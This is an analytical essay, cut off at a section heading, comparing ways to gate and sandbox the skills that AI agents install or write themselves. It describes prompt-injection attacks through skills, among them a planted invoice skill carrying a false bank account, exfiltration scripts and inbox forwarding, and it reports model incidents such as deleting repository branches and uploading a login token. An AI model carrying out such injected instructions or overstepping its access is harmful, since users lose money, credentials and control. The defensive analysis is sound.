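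A company that runs many agents needs rules that an administrator can change. Cisco's DefenseClaw provides these through block and allow lists and a written policy. It checks the lists before scanning a skill, and again afterwards in case an administrator has blocked the skill in the meantime. It applies the policy after the scan. A block list entry takes priority at either check. An allow list entry can exempt a skill from automatic action, but the scan result stays in the audit record, so an investigator can later see what the administrator overrode.

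The outcome is one of six verdicts, as Cisco defines them:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Allowed | The skill is on the allow list, so DefenseClaw takes no automatic action |
| Clean | DefenseClaw records the scan result and takes no action |
| Warning | DefenseClaw records a warning |
| Blocked | The skill is on the block list |
| Rejected | The policy refused the skill, and DefenseClaw may block, disable or quarantine it, depending on its configuration |
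| Scan-error | No scanner was available, or the scanner failed |

None of the verdicts sends the skill to a person. Someone who disagrees with a rejection adds the skill to the allow list and can record a reason, such as a review by the security team. The entry identifies the skill by name, which raises the question of whether the entry should still apply after the skill is updated.

Cisco's *Scanner policies* gives a simplified version of the default rules. They allow a skill with no findings, warn about a medium finding, and block a high or critical finding or anything that matches no rule. This simplified version has no rule for low findings, so it would block a skill with a low finding but let one with a medium finding through with a warning. The full policy may well handle low findings properly. Tests can catch this kind of gap, and Cisco asks developers to write one for every rule they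 add.

Unlike in Hermes Agent, trust in DefenseClaw depends mainly on who signed the skill, and each company chooses its own signers. In Cisco's example, the engineering department's signature lets through a skill with findings up to medium, and the security department's signature lets through one with findings up to high. If DefenseClaw's scanner also graded the sudo command in server-backup as high, the skill would need the security department's signature. No signature in the example lets through a skill with a critical finding.

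A signature is better evidence than a repository's name if the signer has read the skill. If the security department signs whatever colleagues send it, the policy will automatically approve skills the department hasn't checked.

### What a clean verdict can decide

Nous Research calls its own scanner, Skills Guard, "a review aid" in its *Hermes Agent Security Policy*. For skills written by outsiders, the policy treats the operator's review before installation as the real boundary. The operator should read the scripts as well as SKILL.md. The policy doesn't count a way of getting past the scanner's patterns as a security vulnerability, because the patterns examine text that an attacker can shape.

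Yet Hermes Agent's table lets through a community skill with a safe verdict even if nobody has read it, which the agent's security policy warns against. A supporter of scoring could reply that many users would never have read the files anyway, so a scan leaves them better off. That is a good reason to run a scanner, but a much weaker reason for a company to cancel reviews its staff already do.

The tool in skills.sh's *safe-skill-install* entry lets the user choose an automatic mode, off by default, that skips human review when the scanner reports no finding of medium severity or above. The entry warns that a clean scan doesn't guarantee safety, particularly for non-Python files, which the tool checks only against fixed patterns.

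### Moving the threshold

A three-way gate has two thresholds. It allows every skill that scores below *a*, refuses every skill that scores *b* or more, and holds those in between. If *F*(*x*) is the share of skills that score below *x*, then out of *N* skills the gate holds

*N* × (*F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)).

Suppose a company receives 1,000 skills. The worst finding is critical in 30, high in 120 and medium in 300. The other 550 have only low-severity findings or none.

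| Rule | Allowed | Held | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold high, refuse critical | 850 | 120 | 30 |
| Hold medium and high, refuse critical | 550 | 420 | 30 |
| Hold medium, refuse high and critical | 550 | 300 | 150 |
| Refuse high and critical, hold nothing | 850 | 0 | 150 |

At ten minutes a skill, the first rule takes 20 hours of review and the second takes 70. The last requires no review, though the scanner is the same in every row. A short queue therefore doesn't show that the scanner is good, because a company can always empty the queue by allowing or refusing more skills without reviewing them.

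According to the comment at the top of Nous Research's Skills Guard file, any finding blocks a community skill. The code below it treats medium findings as information only, so the comment is probably left over from a stricter version. Under the current rule, a community skill that installs unpinned packages, whose contents may change later, can receive a safe verdict and be installed.

A company's severity threshold also means little unless it names the scanner. Skills.sh publishes results from several security firms. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *hermes-agent* (2026) audit failed a skill and rated its risk high, partly because its documentation tells users to install Hermes Agent by downloading a script and running it immediately, which the audit rated a critical risk. Another audit on skills.sh gave the same install command a medium finding and a risk value of 0.90. A rule that blocks skills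 at high severity would stop this one under the first scanner but, judging by that finding, allow it under the second.

This especially affects automated pipelines. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* describes a scanner that can stop a company's software build when findings reach a chosen severity. If the company changes scanners, or the scanner's maker changes a pattern's severity rating, the same setting lets different skills through.

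In principle, costs could determine the threshold. If reviewing a skill costs *c*, a harmful skill would cause a loss of *L*, and the reviewer would certainly catch it, then review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than *c*/*L*. If a review costs $20 and the loss would be $10,000, review is worthwhile for any skill with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. The threshold is higher if the reviewer is less reliable, because some harmful skills would get through anyway.

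A severity label doesn't supply this probability. To estimate it, a company would have to know how often skills with a given verdict turn out to be harmful, which depends on the scanner's accuracy and on what share of incoming skills are harmful. DefenseClaw's scan results include a confidence value, 0.92 in Cisco's example, but the printed rules use only the severity. Even a well-calibrated confidence value might be only the probability that the skill contains a shell command, rather than the probability that it is harmful.

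### When a scan fails

A scanner can crash, lose its network connection or fail to read a file. The gate must then either let the skill through (failing open) or hold it (failing closed).

Nous Research's Skills Guard handles some failures permissively and others strictly. If it can't read a text file, for example because of an unexpected character encoding, it reports no findings, so the file looks the same as a harmless one. But it treats a skill as dangerous if the verdict isn't in its install table, and it treats a source with an unknown trust level as a community source.

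Tools tend to skip optional checks without telling the user. Hermes Agent skips its second scan without a message if the user hasn't installed NVIDIA's scanner. The safe-skill-install tool likewise skips VirusTotal if the user hasn't set it up. Neither omission is serious in itself, since other checks still run, but a user who knows the product supports the extra scan may assume it ran.

DefenseClaw gives a failed scan its own verdict, scan-error, to distinguish it from a clean one. Cisco explains what causes a scan-error but doesn't specify whether the skill then stays active. An administrator should find out before relying on the gate, because DefenseClaw checks folders that are already on the disk, and the agent may be able to use the skill if DefenseClaw takes no action after an error.

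Failing open lets people keep working when the scanner breaks, but it is easier to attack because an attacker only has to make the scanner fail on a malicious script instead of disguising the script. Failing closed removes that opportunity, but every installation stops during an outage, and an administrator under pressure may turn the gate off and forget to turn it back on.

When the scanner fails, holding the skill is better than permanently refusing it, because the failure is not evidence about the skill. The gate can rescan automatically once the scanner recovers and call on a person only if the same file keeps causing the failure, since a file that repeatedly breaks a working scanner warrants review anyway.

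## The view that agents should extend themselves and changes should be reversible

Some developers would let an agent immediately save the skills it writes from its own work and give its owner an easy way to undo the changes. This view doesn't cover packages that strangers publish. The owner wouldn't read each draft and would step in only when a change turned out badly.

They argue in part that most of these skills are probably ordinary procedures. In the sample notice in OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, the agent has "tightened the rollback step" of a skill called deploy-staging. According to the November edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, a background review should search a conversation for a correction from the user, a method that took trial and error to find, or a wrong step in an existing skill. The review should leave out secrets, guesses and the details of a single order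 or booking, and most reviews should change nothing. These are instructions to a model, so they don't measure what agents actually save.

They also argue that an agent learns nothing from a draft while it awaits approval. The loss is small for a new skill but larger when the draft repairs a skill already in use, because the approval gate keeps the faulty version live. Suppose the deploy-staging skill lists two commands in the wrong order, and the agent discovers this on Monday and drafts a fix. If the owner reads drafts on Fridays, every deployment until then starts from instructions the agent knows to be wrong.

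The rest of the case is about cost. Suppose that reading a change takes *c* minutes, a share *p* of changes are bad, undoing one takes *u* minutes, and a bad change does damage worth *d* minutes before someone undoes it. Letting changes apply at once is cheaper than reading them all when

*p* × (*u* + *d*) < *c*.

If reading a change takes five minutes, one change in 20 is bad and undoing it takes ten minutes, immediate changes take less time overall as long as the average damage from a bad one stays below 90 minutes of work. A clumsy inbox routine does much less damage than that, and a leaked password does far more. The formula favors approval, because it assumes that a reader catches every bad change and that waiting does no harm. But using it requires rough estimates of the share of changes that are bad (*p*) and the average damage (*d*), which depends heavily on how soon the owner notices.

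### OpenClaw's move from approval to undo

OpenClaw began 2026 on the other side of this argument and changed its defaults in steps:

| Documentation from | Prompt when the agent applies a draft | Learning from finished work | Way back from a learned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | On | Off; if turned on, it only produces drafts | Recovery data saved when a draft goes live |
| 15 July | Off | Off; if turned on, it only produces drafts | The same |
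| 20 September | Off | On; background edits go live directly | The owner's own backups, for background edits |
| 28 November | None, because changes no longer start as drafts | On; changes go live directly | A saved version before every change, with undo |

In July, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* still promised that the feature would not "silently change agent behavior".

OpenClaw dropped the prompts in *v2026.8.1* because they were "redundant", according to the release notes. A prompt is redundant when the user has just typed "apply the morning-catchup proposal", since they have already made that decision, but not when the agent applies a draft that nobody asked for. The same release made self-learning automatic on new installations, while people who upgraded kept their existing setting.

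OpenClaw gave a fuller defence in September. The edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning* from the 20th has a section on why automatic learning is a safe default:

- The reviewer's file tools stay inside the folder for learned skills.
- The review gets no permissions beyond those of the conversation it examines.
- It runs separately, so the user's own work never waits for it.
- The agent reads the relevant files in full and checks its own edits.

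The first two points limit where the review can write and what powers it has, but only partly, because the review could also run shell commands. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* warned that the folder restriction "is not a shell sandbox". The third point is a convenience. Only the fourth concerns the text of the skill, and that check comes from the same model that did the original work, so the model may well repeat its own misunderstanding.

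Recovery was also weakest in September. When an agent repaired a skill during a conversation, the program scanned the patch and saved recovery data before applying it, and OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring* restricted such repairs to skills the agent had used in that run. Background edits had neither safeguard. OpenClaw told users to rely on backups and acknowledged that an agent could make an incorrect edit. For a while, the changes users were least likely to see were also the hardest to reverse. OpenClaw allowed immediate changes before it had the undo feature that is supposed to justify them.

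A beta release in mid-October added undo and, according to an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, removed the proposal system. For anyone who had chosen to review drafts, upgrading switched learning off. This was cautious, since the alternative was to start applying changes for people who had asked to see them first, but the guide warns that it happened without notice. By late November an optional draft mode was back. In this mode, a background review saves a complete proposed skill with its reason, and the owner can compare it with the live version, apply it or discard it.

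### How a learned change is made and undone

In the November version, the agent makes every change to a learned skill through one tool. Before each change, the tool saves a full copy of the skill. It then checks the new text, writes it, and records who changed the skill, when and why. The change takes effect from the agent's next turn, so a task already under way may finish using the old text.

OpenClaw still blocks a write if the scanner reports a critical finding, such as a password written out in the text, and the error message identifies the file, line and rule. It therefore combines undo with a small automatic gate. Blocking the write is valuable because undo would be a poor remedy for a stored password, which would remain in earlier copies of the skill.

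OpenClaw also restricted the background review, which can now run only the skill tool. If the review tries to use the shell or send a message, it gets a reply that the tool isn't available. It must read a skill before editing it and can make at most one change per review, though merging two overlapping skills counts as one change.

After a background change, the web interface shows a row marked "Learned", with a link to each changed skill and an Undo button. Owners have several ways to reverse a change:

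- Pressing Undo reverses everything that one review did. It restores the skills the review changed and archives any it created.
- Saying "undo" in the conversation asks the agent to restore the previous version.
- A skill's history page lets the owner compare saved versions and restore a particular one.

Restoring also saves the current copy first, so the owner can reverse a mistaken undo.

Undoing a change depends on the owner noticing it. Notices in chat apps are off by default and are never sent to Slack. Without one, someone who talks to the agent only through a chat app will learn of a background change by visiting the web interface or seeing the agent behave differently. The unofficial guide recommends looking through the saved skills now and then, especially if the agent handles a shell, email or money. This is sensible, but it requires some of the reading that undo was supposed to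 save.

OpenClaw also archives a learned skill without asking if nobody has used or changed it for 30 days. Archiving hides the skill from the agent but keeps its files. The interface flags skills after two weeks without use. Archiving limits how long a forgotten bad skill stays available, which approval at the start can't do. It suits monthly and quarterly work badly, because a skill for quarterly accounts would be archived between quarters and someone would have to restore it. OpenClaw leaves archiving off for agents that run on OpenAI's Codex program, because Codex reads skills through its own shell and OpenClaw can't detect which ones are in use.

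Another automatic process, called the skill diet, shortens one oversized skill a day. Shortening instructions is risky because a rule such as "never email the client before legal has signed off" can look like padding. A separate model call compares the old and new texts rule by rule and reports any rule that the rewrite dropped, weakened or moved out of reach. The program allows one repair, and if a second comparison still finds a problem, the skill stays as it was. This is closer to a real review than anything a new lesson goes through, although language models do both the rewriting and the checking.

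These arrangements cover only skills that the agent wrote, not plugins, marketplace skills or skills that people write by hand, so undo can't replace a gate on installations. The lists that restrict which skills an agent may use also don't apply to learned skills, so an agent with twelve approved skills may use a thirteenth that it wrote itself. Administrators can archive that skill or deny the agent the tool that writes skills. Each learned skill belongs to a single agent, however, so a mistake doesn't spread to a whole fleet.

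### Hermes Agent's wider freedom

By default, Nous Research also lets its agent, Hermes Agent, write skills without approval or a scan. Hermes Agent has broader access than OpenClaw's agent and can modify or delete any skill, including those the user installed from a marketplace. If a user reads a marketplace skill before installing it and the agent later rewrites a step, the user hasn't reviewed the new step. Hermes Agent also skips updates for skills whose files have changed since installation, to avoid overwriting local edits. The agent's own edits presumably count as local edits, so an edited skill would miss its author's later fixes unless the user forces the update.

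The methods for undoing changes are less uniform than in OpenClaw. One command restores a bundled skill to its original text, and a forced update does much the same for a marketplace skill. For skills the agent creates, the user can choose a folder tracked by Git, a version control system, which keeps earlier versions if somebody commits them. A user who leaves the approval setting off should probably set this up before the agent has created many skills.

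### The argument that the agent already has a shell

Supporters of letting agents write skills without approval also argue that requiring approval doesn't limit what an agent can do, even if changes can't be undone. An agent with a shell can already delete files, read passwords and contact outside servers. In their view, writing the same commands into a skill gives it no new power.

This is largely right for a single session. An agent hijacked by a malicious email doesn't need a skill to send files away. With an unrestricted shell, it can probably also bypass a gate on the official skill tool.

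The argument is weaker across sessions, because a skill outlasts the conversation in which the agent wrote it, and a later session may have more access. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page one morning, when it is logged in to nothing important, and saves a skill for "preparing invoices" with an altered bank account number. At the end of the month, the user opens the accounting system and asks for invoices. The morning session had a shell but no access to the accounts, and the attack reached them through the saved skill.

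Not every part of an agent has a shell. OpenClaw's background review can no longer run commands, so writing a skill is the most powerful action it can take and its only way to affect what a later session does in the shell. OpenClaw also withholds the skill tool from sandboxed sessions, which the shell argument can't explain. Whatever OpenClaw's reason, this restriction prevents a sandboxed session from using a skill to leave instructions for a later session outside the sandbox.

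So the argument works best for a single user whose agent always runs with the same broad powers and rarely reads anything from strangers. If the agent's powers vary between sessions, a skill can carry instructions from a session with few powers to one with more. Reviewing the skill can catch those instructions before the agent follows them with its greater powers, which checking the first session's commands can't do.

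### Harm that undo leaves in place

The main objection to relying on undo is that it restores a file but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done with it. Suppose the agent learns that a supplier answers faster when support requests include the full log, so it adds "attach the log" to its support skill. The log contains a database password. The agent sends three requests on Monday, and on Tuesday the owner spots the change and presses Undo. This restores the skill, but the supplier still has three copies of the password. The owner has to change the password, find out whether anyone has used it, and ask the supplier to delete the messages.

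The scanner would not have helped here, because the skill's text contains no password or dangerous command. Reading the draft might have helped if the reader knew what the logs contained, but that is a fair amount to expect. An owner who approved "attach the log" without thinking would be no better off than one who had never seen it.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models took more initiative than the user intended. In one case, a model misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, a model uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic doesn't attribute these incidents to learned skills, but they show that whether harm can be undone depends on the action. A team can restore a deleted branch if someone still has a copy, but it can't make an exposed token secret again and has to replace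 it.

This suggests sorting changes by what the skill will do, which neither OpenClaw nor Hermes Agent does by default. Changes to a skill that formats notes or searches a local folder can apply immediately, because the owner can correct the results afterwards. If a skill sends messages, pays bills, publishes or handles credentials, the owner should read changes before they apply, or the program should ask before the skill acts. But a single edit can move a skill from the first group to the second, as happened with the support skill, and a program that sorted skills only when the agent first created them would miss this.

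### When small changes add up

Undo is also awkward when no single change is clearly bad. A deployment skill might include a slow test. The user interrupts the test once because a fix is urgent, and the background review adds "the slow test can wait if the fix is urgent". Weeks later, another review makes the test optional because the user usually wants deployments quickly. A third removes it because no recent deployment has used it. Each edit has some support in a real conversation, and an owner looking at any one of them might let it stand, but together they have removed a safeguard that the owner never decided to give up.

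A learned skill also affects the evidence the agent later learns from. Once an edit makes the test optional, the agent completes a series of quick deployments without it, and in the next review skipping the test appears to work. The same method may then be copied into other skills. Undoing the first edit leaves those copies in place, because OpenClaw's undo works on one review or one skill at a time.

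OpenClaw keeps only the ten newest versions of each skill. When the agent changes a skill for the eleventh time, the original text drops out of the store, and archiving and restoring also take up places among the ten. A skill that changes every working day would lose its original text in a little over two weeks. The record of who changed what is also limited to 500 entries per agent. The skill diet's rule-by-rule comparison doesn't help with gradual weakening, because it compares the rewrite with the version just before it, in which the test may already be optional.

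An owner can guard against this without approving each edit. They can keep a dated copy of the important skills outside the agent's reach and compare it with the live versions every month or so. The missing test would then appear as one deleted line, which is much easier to judge than three reasonable edits spread over several weeks. The owner can also put the rules that must never change somewhere the learning process can't write, such as a hand-written skill in OpenClaw, and let the agent revise the rest.

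## The view that powers should be approved and limited, not packages

People who hold a fourth view assume that some bad skills will get past any check, so they would limit what every skill can reach. A reviewer can miss a problem, and undoing a change comes too late for some kinds of harm. Each skill would come with a list of the powers it needs, such as reading one folder or contacting one web address. A person or a company policy would grant some of these powers, and the agent program would enforce the limits while the skill runs.

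The security firm CertiK makes this case in *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*. It points out that Apple doesn't rely on App Store review alone and also has the operating system confine each app. To show what a review can miss, CertiK published a web-search skill with a deliberate bug on ClawHub. The skill was meant to load a formatting module from a local address, but a server could send a crafted reply that substituted a different address, and the skill would import whatever code it found there.

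OpenClaw's own review marked the skill suspicious, but the skill still installed without a meaningful warning because VirusTotal hadn't returned a result. When CertiK asked the agent to use the skill, the calculator opened on the host machine, so an attacker could have run any command. A web search needs network access but doesn't need to start programs on the host, so a narrow sandbox should have made the bug much less useful to an attacker. CertiK doesn't report testing this, so its demonstration is evidence against relying on review but only indirect evidence for containment.

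CertiK recommends that agent programs sandbox third-party skills by default and enforce separate permissions for each one. CertiK has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also offers a skill scanner, so it has no obvious reason to favor this conclusion.

### The powers an invoice skill needs

Suppose a small company installs a skill called sort-invoices. The skill reads PDF invoices from one folder, saves a copy of each under the supplier's name, and adds the date, amount and account number to a spreadsheet. The company might decide on its powers as follows:

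| Power | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the folder of new invoices | Grant | The skill has to read them |
| Write to the sorted folder and the spreadsheet | Grant | The results go there |
| Run the PDF script that comes with the skill | Grant, without network access | The script only extracts text |
| Read the rest of the disk | Refuse | The invoices are all in one place |
| Send email or contact websites | Refuse | Sorting is local work |
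| Read passwords and login tokens | Refuse | The skill doesn't log in to anything |
| Pay a supplier | Refuse | Recording an invoice is a separate job from paying it |
| Install software or schedule jobs | Refuse | The skill runs when someone asks for it |

With these limits, an invoice with hidden instructions can't make the agent send the company's accounts to a stranger. It could still make the agent write a false account number in the spreadsheet, and a colleague who pays suppliers from that spreadsheet would then send the money to the attacker. To prevent this, the colleague has to check account numbers against an independent record before paying. The skill could also file an invoice under the wrong supplier, so that the company misses the payment date. Read-only originals would help with that problem.

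Badhe and colleagues state the basic rule formally. A skill *s* may start in a situation *x* only if

*T*(*s*) ⊆ *T*permitted(*x*),

where *T*(*s*) is the set of tools the skill declares and *T*permitted(*x*) is the set that the situation allows. The rule depends on an honest declaration, and also on how narrowly the tools are defined. If sort-invoices declares "shell" and the session allows a shell, the skill passes, although a shell can reach nearly everything the company wanted to refuse.

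### How SkillGuard enforces a declaration

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed system modelled on Android's app permissions. It defines 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups: storage, code repositories, the network, running programs, hardware, system settings, secrets and the agent's own tools. Each permission combines an object with an action, such as WRITE_FILE or POST_WEB (sending data to a website). The permissions also cover loading text into the agent's context, because a skill's text can steer the agent before it calls any tool.

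A skill's author lists the permissions the skill needs in a file called a manifest. Each entry sets whether the program allows the action, asks the user or denies it, and can add constraints such as a permitted folder. For sort-invoices, one entry could allow WRITE_FILE only in the sorted folder.

SkillGuard then works through the agent program's hooks:

1. At the start of a session, it loads the workspace's default permissions.
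2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in that skill's manifest.
3. Before each tool call, it translates the call into a permission and looks for an entry that matches, including its constraints.
4. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session keeps the original constraints, so a user who approves writing to the sorted folder doesn't open up the rest of the disk.
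5. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the permissions they would need. SkillGuard checks these too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for editing Word documents. An attacker adds a plausible instruction to run a supposed backup script that sends the document to the attacker's server. The second model finds that the script needs the POST_WEB permission. The manifest doesn't include it, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

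This last step has some of the weaknesses of a scanner, because it relies on a model to interpret code that an attacker may have disguised. A sandbox that cuts off the network works regardless of what the script contains. But SkillGuard also covers actions that an ordinary sandbox can't distinguish, such as reading a web page and posting data to it.

SkillGuard also appears to pool permissions. It checks each action against everything the current session permits, and the session collects permissions from every skill the agent has loaded. If *P*(0) is the workspace's default set and *P*(*i*) is the set for skill *i*, then after loading *n* skills the agent can use

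*P*(0) ∪ *P*(1) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*n*).

Suppose the company also has a skill that emails customers. If the agent loads both skills in one session, a malicious invoice could exploit the email permission, even though the company denied sort-invoices that permission. Running each skill in a separate session would avoid this but would be less convenient.

### How well SkillGuard worked

Pan and colleagues first checked whether their list of objects was complete. They took 1,260 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace, 20 from each of its 63 categories. Two of the researchers marked every instruction to act on a specific resource and found such instructions in 784 skills. Of the 1,408 objects they recorded, all but one were already on the list. This shows that the list can describe what skills do, but skill authors may still describe their skills inaccurately.

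They then tested the defence on 50 cases from SkillInject, a public set of harmless skills and altered versions with malicious instructions. In one version of each attack, the instruction blends in with the skill's normal work, and in the other it is blunt. The table gives the results without and with SkillGuard:

| Agent program and model | Blended attacks that succeeded, out of 50 | Blunt attacks that succeeded, out of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
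|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39, out of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32, out of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29, out of 41 |

Across the three programs, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for blended attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for blunt ones. Even so, more than half of the blended attacks that had worked on Gemini CLI still worked. Claude Code had little room to improve because it refused suspicious instructions more often from the start. It also finished fewer legitimate tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because it couldn't carry them out.

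SkillGuard's drawbacks also varied by agent. Codex CLI no longer completed eight of the 40 legitimate tasks it had completed before. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but a company would probably consider losing a fifth of its agent's completed work more serious. Average running time nearly doubled on Codex CLI and rose by 42% on Gemini CLI, but it fell by 43% on Claude Code, which tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something. Token use rose by about a quarter on average.

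The manifests in this test were better than most real ones would be. Two authors read each harmless skill, sometimes ran it, and wrote its manifest by hand before comparing notes. The attack came in an altered version of the skill, and the attacker couldn't edit the manifest. The test therefore resembles an attack on a skill that somebody has already described accurately. An attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest, and can declare POST_WEB. The manifests also contain 171 entries, at an average of 7.4 per skill. That works out to about 23 distinct skills, so many of the 50 cases probably share a skill.

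Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the protection, because the test approved every declared action and a real user might refuse some. That is true of declared actions. But they say in one place that SkillGuard asks the user about undeclared actions, and in another that it blocks them, as it did in the test. If a real product asked instead, some users would say yes, and the protection could be weaker than in the test.

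Permissions can't stop a skill from misusing the access it already has, as two of the successful attacks show. In one, an altered email skill had the agent forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill already had permission to send email, so SkillGuard allowed it. In the other, a document skill had the agent replace politically sensitive words, which takes the same permissions as any other edit. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular web addresses. That would stop an email skill from contacting an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't prevent the word changes or forwarding through the usual email service.

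### What skills can reach and what authors declare

Any system of this kind depends on knowing what a skill needs, and authors currently provide little help. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills that they collected from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files and listed the powers that the files gave evidence of:

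| Power | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Contacting the network | 31% |
| Reading credentials | 13% |

About 70% of the skills had at least one power that the study classes as elevated. The sample left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses, so these rates don't apply to either marketplace as a whole. The scanner belongs to a company that employs several of the study's authors, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the results. The figures describe what a skill could do, which was much more than it did in one test run. Half of the skills could use a shell, but the researchers recorded shell calls for only about one in twelve.

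Among the powerful skills, those with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and 315 had a suspicious or malicious one. A gate that screens only for malice would let the 1,306 benign skills through with whatever powers the agent has.

Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools in the allowed-tools field. Of those 770, 59% left out something their files could do and 39% listed something they didn't seem to need, with some doing both. The other 22% had declarations that matched their files. Skills can't use the field to declare access to credentials, one of the powers a reviewer would most want to know about.

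In Claude Code, listing a tool in this field lets the skill use it without a confirmation prompt. Despite the field's name, every other tool remains available. If an author lists too few tools, the list misleads the reviewer but the prompts stay in place. Listing too many removes prompts that the user might have wanted.

In older systems with enforced permissions, such as Android, developers mostly asked for too much. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of enforcement for skills, since an author loses nothing by leaving a power out. If agent programs started enforcing declarations, authors would probably start asking for too much as well, because a missing permission would break the skill but an unnecessary one wouldn't. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a skill that fixes code formatting asks to read and write every file, contact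 any website and run any shell script. The study found 94 skills that matched this pattern.

Even careful authors can write uninformative declarations. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of research skills in which 100 of 163 declare their tools, a far higher share than in the marketplaces. But almost all of the 100 declare tools for reading files, writing files and running commands, so the declarations hardly distinguish one skill from another. A useful declaration for sort-invoices would have to name the folders.

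Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could work out each skill's powers from its files, instead of trusting its author. They haven't built such a system, and reading the files can't show everything an agent will do, because agents improvise. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) ran one agent in a sandbox with 39 real skills and recorded 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the skill's documentation. About 35% had a kind of consequence that none of the documentation's code examples showed.

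This is a good reason to check actions as they happen. Taneja and Weber, who work for the company Pheo, also tested a gate that does so. They chose 53 skills that had passed ClawHub's checks but described an action the gate was set to forbid. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. The sample is small, though. A gate that missed one attempt in ten would still stop 23 in a row about 9% of the time.

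### When the right powers depend on the task

A fixed list of permissions can be too broad for one request and too narrow for another. If the company sometimes asks sort-invoices to email a summary to its accountant, the skill needs permission to send email. It still has that permission when someone asks it only to sort this week's invoices.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore judge each action against the user's request. Under their definition, a sensitive action *a* goes too far for a request *p* if

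¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*).

Either the request didn't authorise the action or the task would succeed without it. One skill they found logs a user's focused work sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to collect and send out the computer's network settings and command history, and to send the report to someone on Telegram.

SkillScope looks for such actions before anyone uses the skill. It maps the skill's instructions and scripts, and a language model writes requests that should lead to each suspect action. SkillScope then runs every request twice in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without it. Another model call judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

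Wu and colleagues applied this to 68,312 skills and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or almost 10%. In most of these, the excess came from the written instructions rather than a script. After checking 300 of the positive results by hand, they estimated that about 94% were correct.

SkillScope can also repair a skill by allowing the excessive action only under a condition, such as "send the report only if the user asks". In tests on 95 skills, this reduced the number of excessive actions from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers removed the actions instead, the agent completed only 144. Many of these powers were therefore useful for some requests, and refusing them permanently would have stopped the skills from doing legitimate work.

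But the condition is text in SKILL.md, so the agent has to notice and obey it. Some of the 54 remaining actions occurred because the agent overlooked the condition among the other instructions. The agent might also be misled by a malicious invoice into believing that the user had asked for an email. The method works better for carelessly written skills than for hostile ones, and Wu and colleagues recommend sandboxes and runtime controls for attacks that their tests can't observe.

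### More prompts during work

Limiting powers can interrupt people more often than approving packages. SkillGuard requires a decision for every permission it classes as dangerous, including writing a file. If sort-invoices handles 40 invoices, a user who chooses "allow once" might face 40 prompts. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Pan and colleagues approved everything automatically in their test, so it doesn't show how often a real user would have to answer.

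CertiK says that if a sandbox keeps asking for confirmation or breaks common skills, users turn it off, and protection then depends on review again. Granting permissions for longer reduces the number of prompts, but *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that permissions can remain valid across sessions and that the agent may later use them in ways the user didn't expect.

The best way to avoid most prompts is to set a narrow boundary once. The company can give sort-invoices access to two folders and its spreadsheet, but not the network, and let it work there without asking. The program should ask only when the skill needs something outside that boundary, such as contacting a website, which is unusual enough for an invoice sorter to deserve attention.

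### How a sandbox lets a gate allow more

A narrow boundary also reduces the number of skills that need review before installation. In the earlier cost example, a $20 review was worth doing if the chance of losing $10,000 was above 1 in 500. If the sandbox limits the loss to $400, perhaps the cost of re-sorting a few months of invoices, the threshold rises to 1 in 20, so the company can accept skills it knows much less about.

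This works only if the possible loss is actually limited. If someone pays suppliers straight from the spreadsheet, one false account number could cost far more than $400, even though the skill never acted outside its folders. The company's estimate of the loss has to include what people and other programs will do with the skill's output.

A gate could automatically allow any skill that can work with one folder, no network and no credentials, and enforce those limits whatever its author declared. A skill that runs shell commands could still qualify, because commands inside such a sandbox can't reach much. If a skill needs more access, the gate would hold it for human approval, especially if it needs a dangerous combination of powers.

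Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read credentials and contact the network, and 628 that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. They consider the second group, about a tenth of their sample, small enough for people to read by hand.

The sandbox has to contain both the skill's scripts and the agent while it follows the skill. Otherwise the agent could follow instructions in SKILL.md to send the invoices with its own email tool, even though the script has no network access. One solution is to run sort-invoices in a separate agent session that has only the tools and folders in its grant. This also keeps its permissions separate from those of other skills, so the company can approve an email skill without letting the invoice sorter send mail.

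## Can scanners tell harmful skills from useful ones?

Estimates of how many marketplace skills are harmful range from about one in 600 to nearly half. Where harmful skills are common, a scanner can produce a useful list of suspects, but where they are rare, the same scanner can produce mostly false alarms. A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong decision, but skills that need email, passwords or the open web still need some kind of check.

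### What researchers have counted

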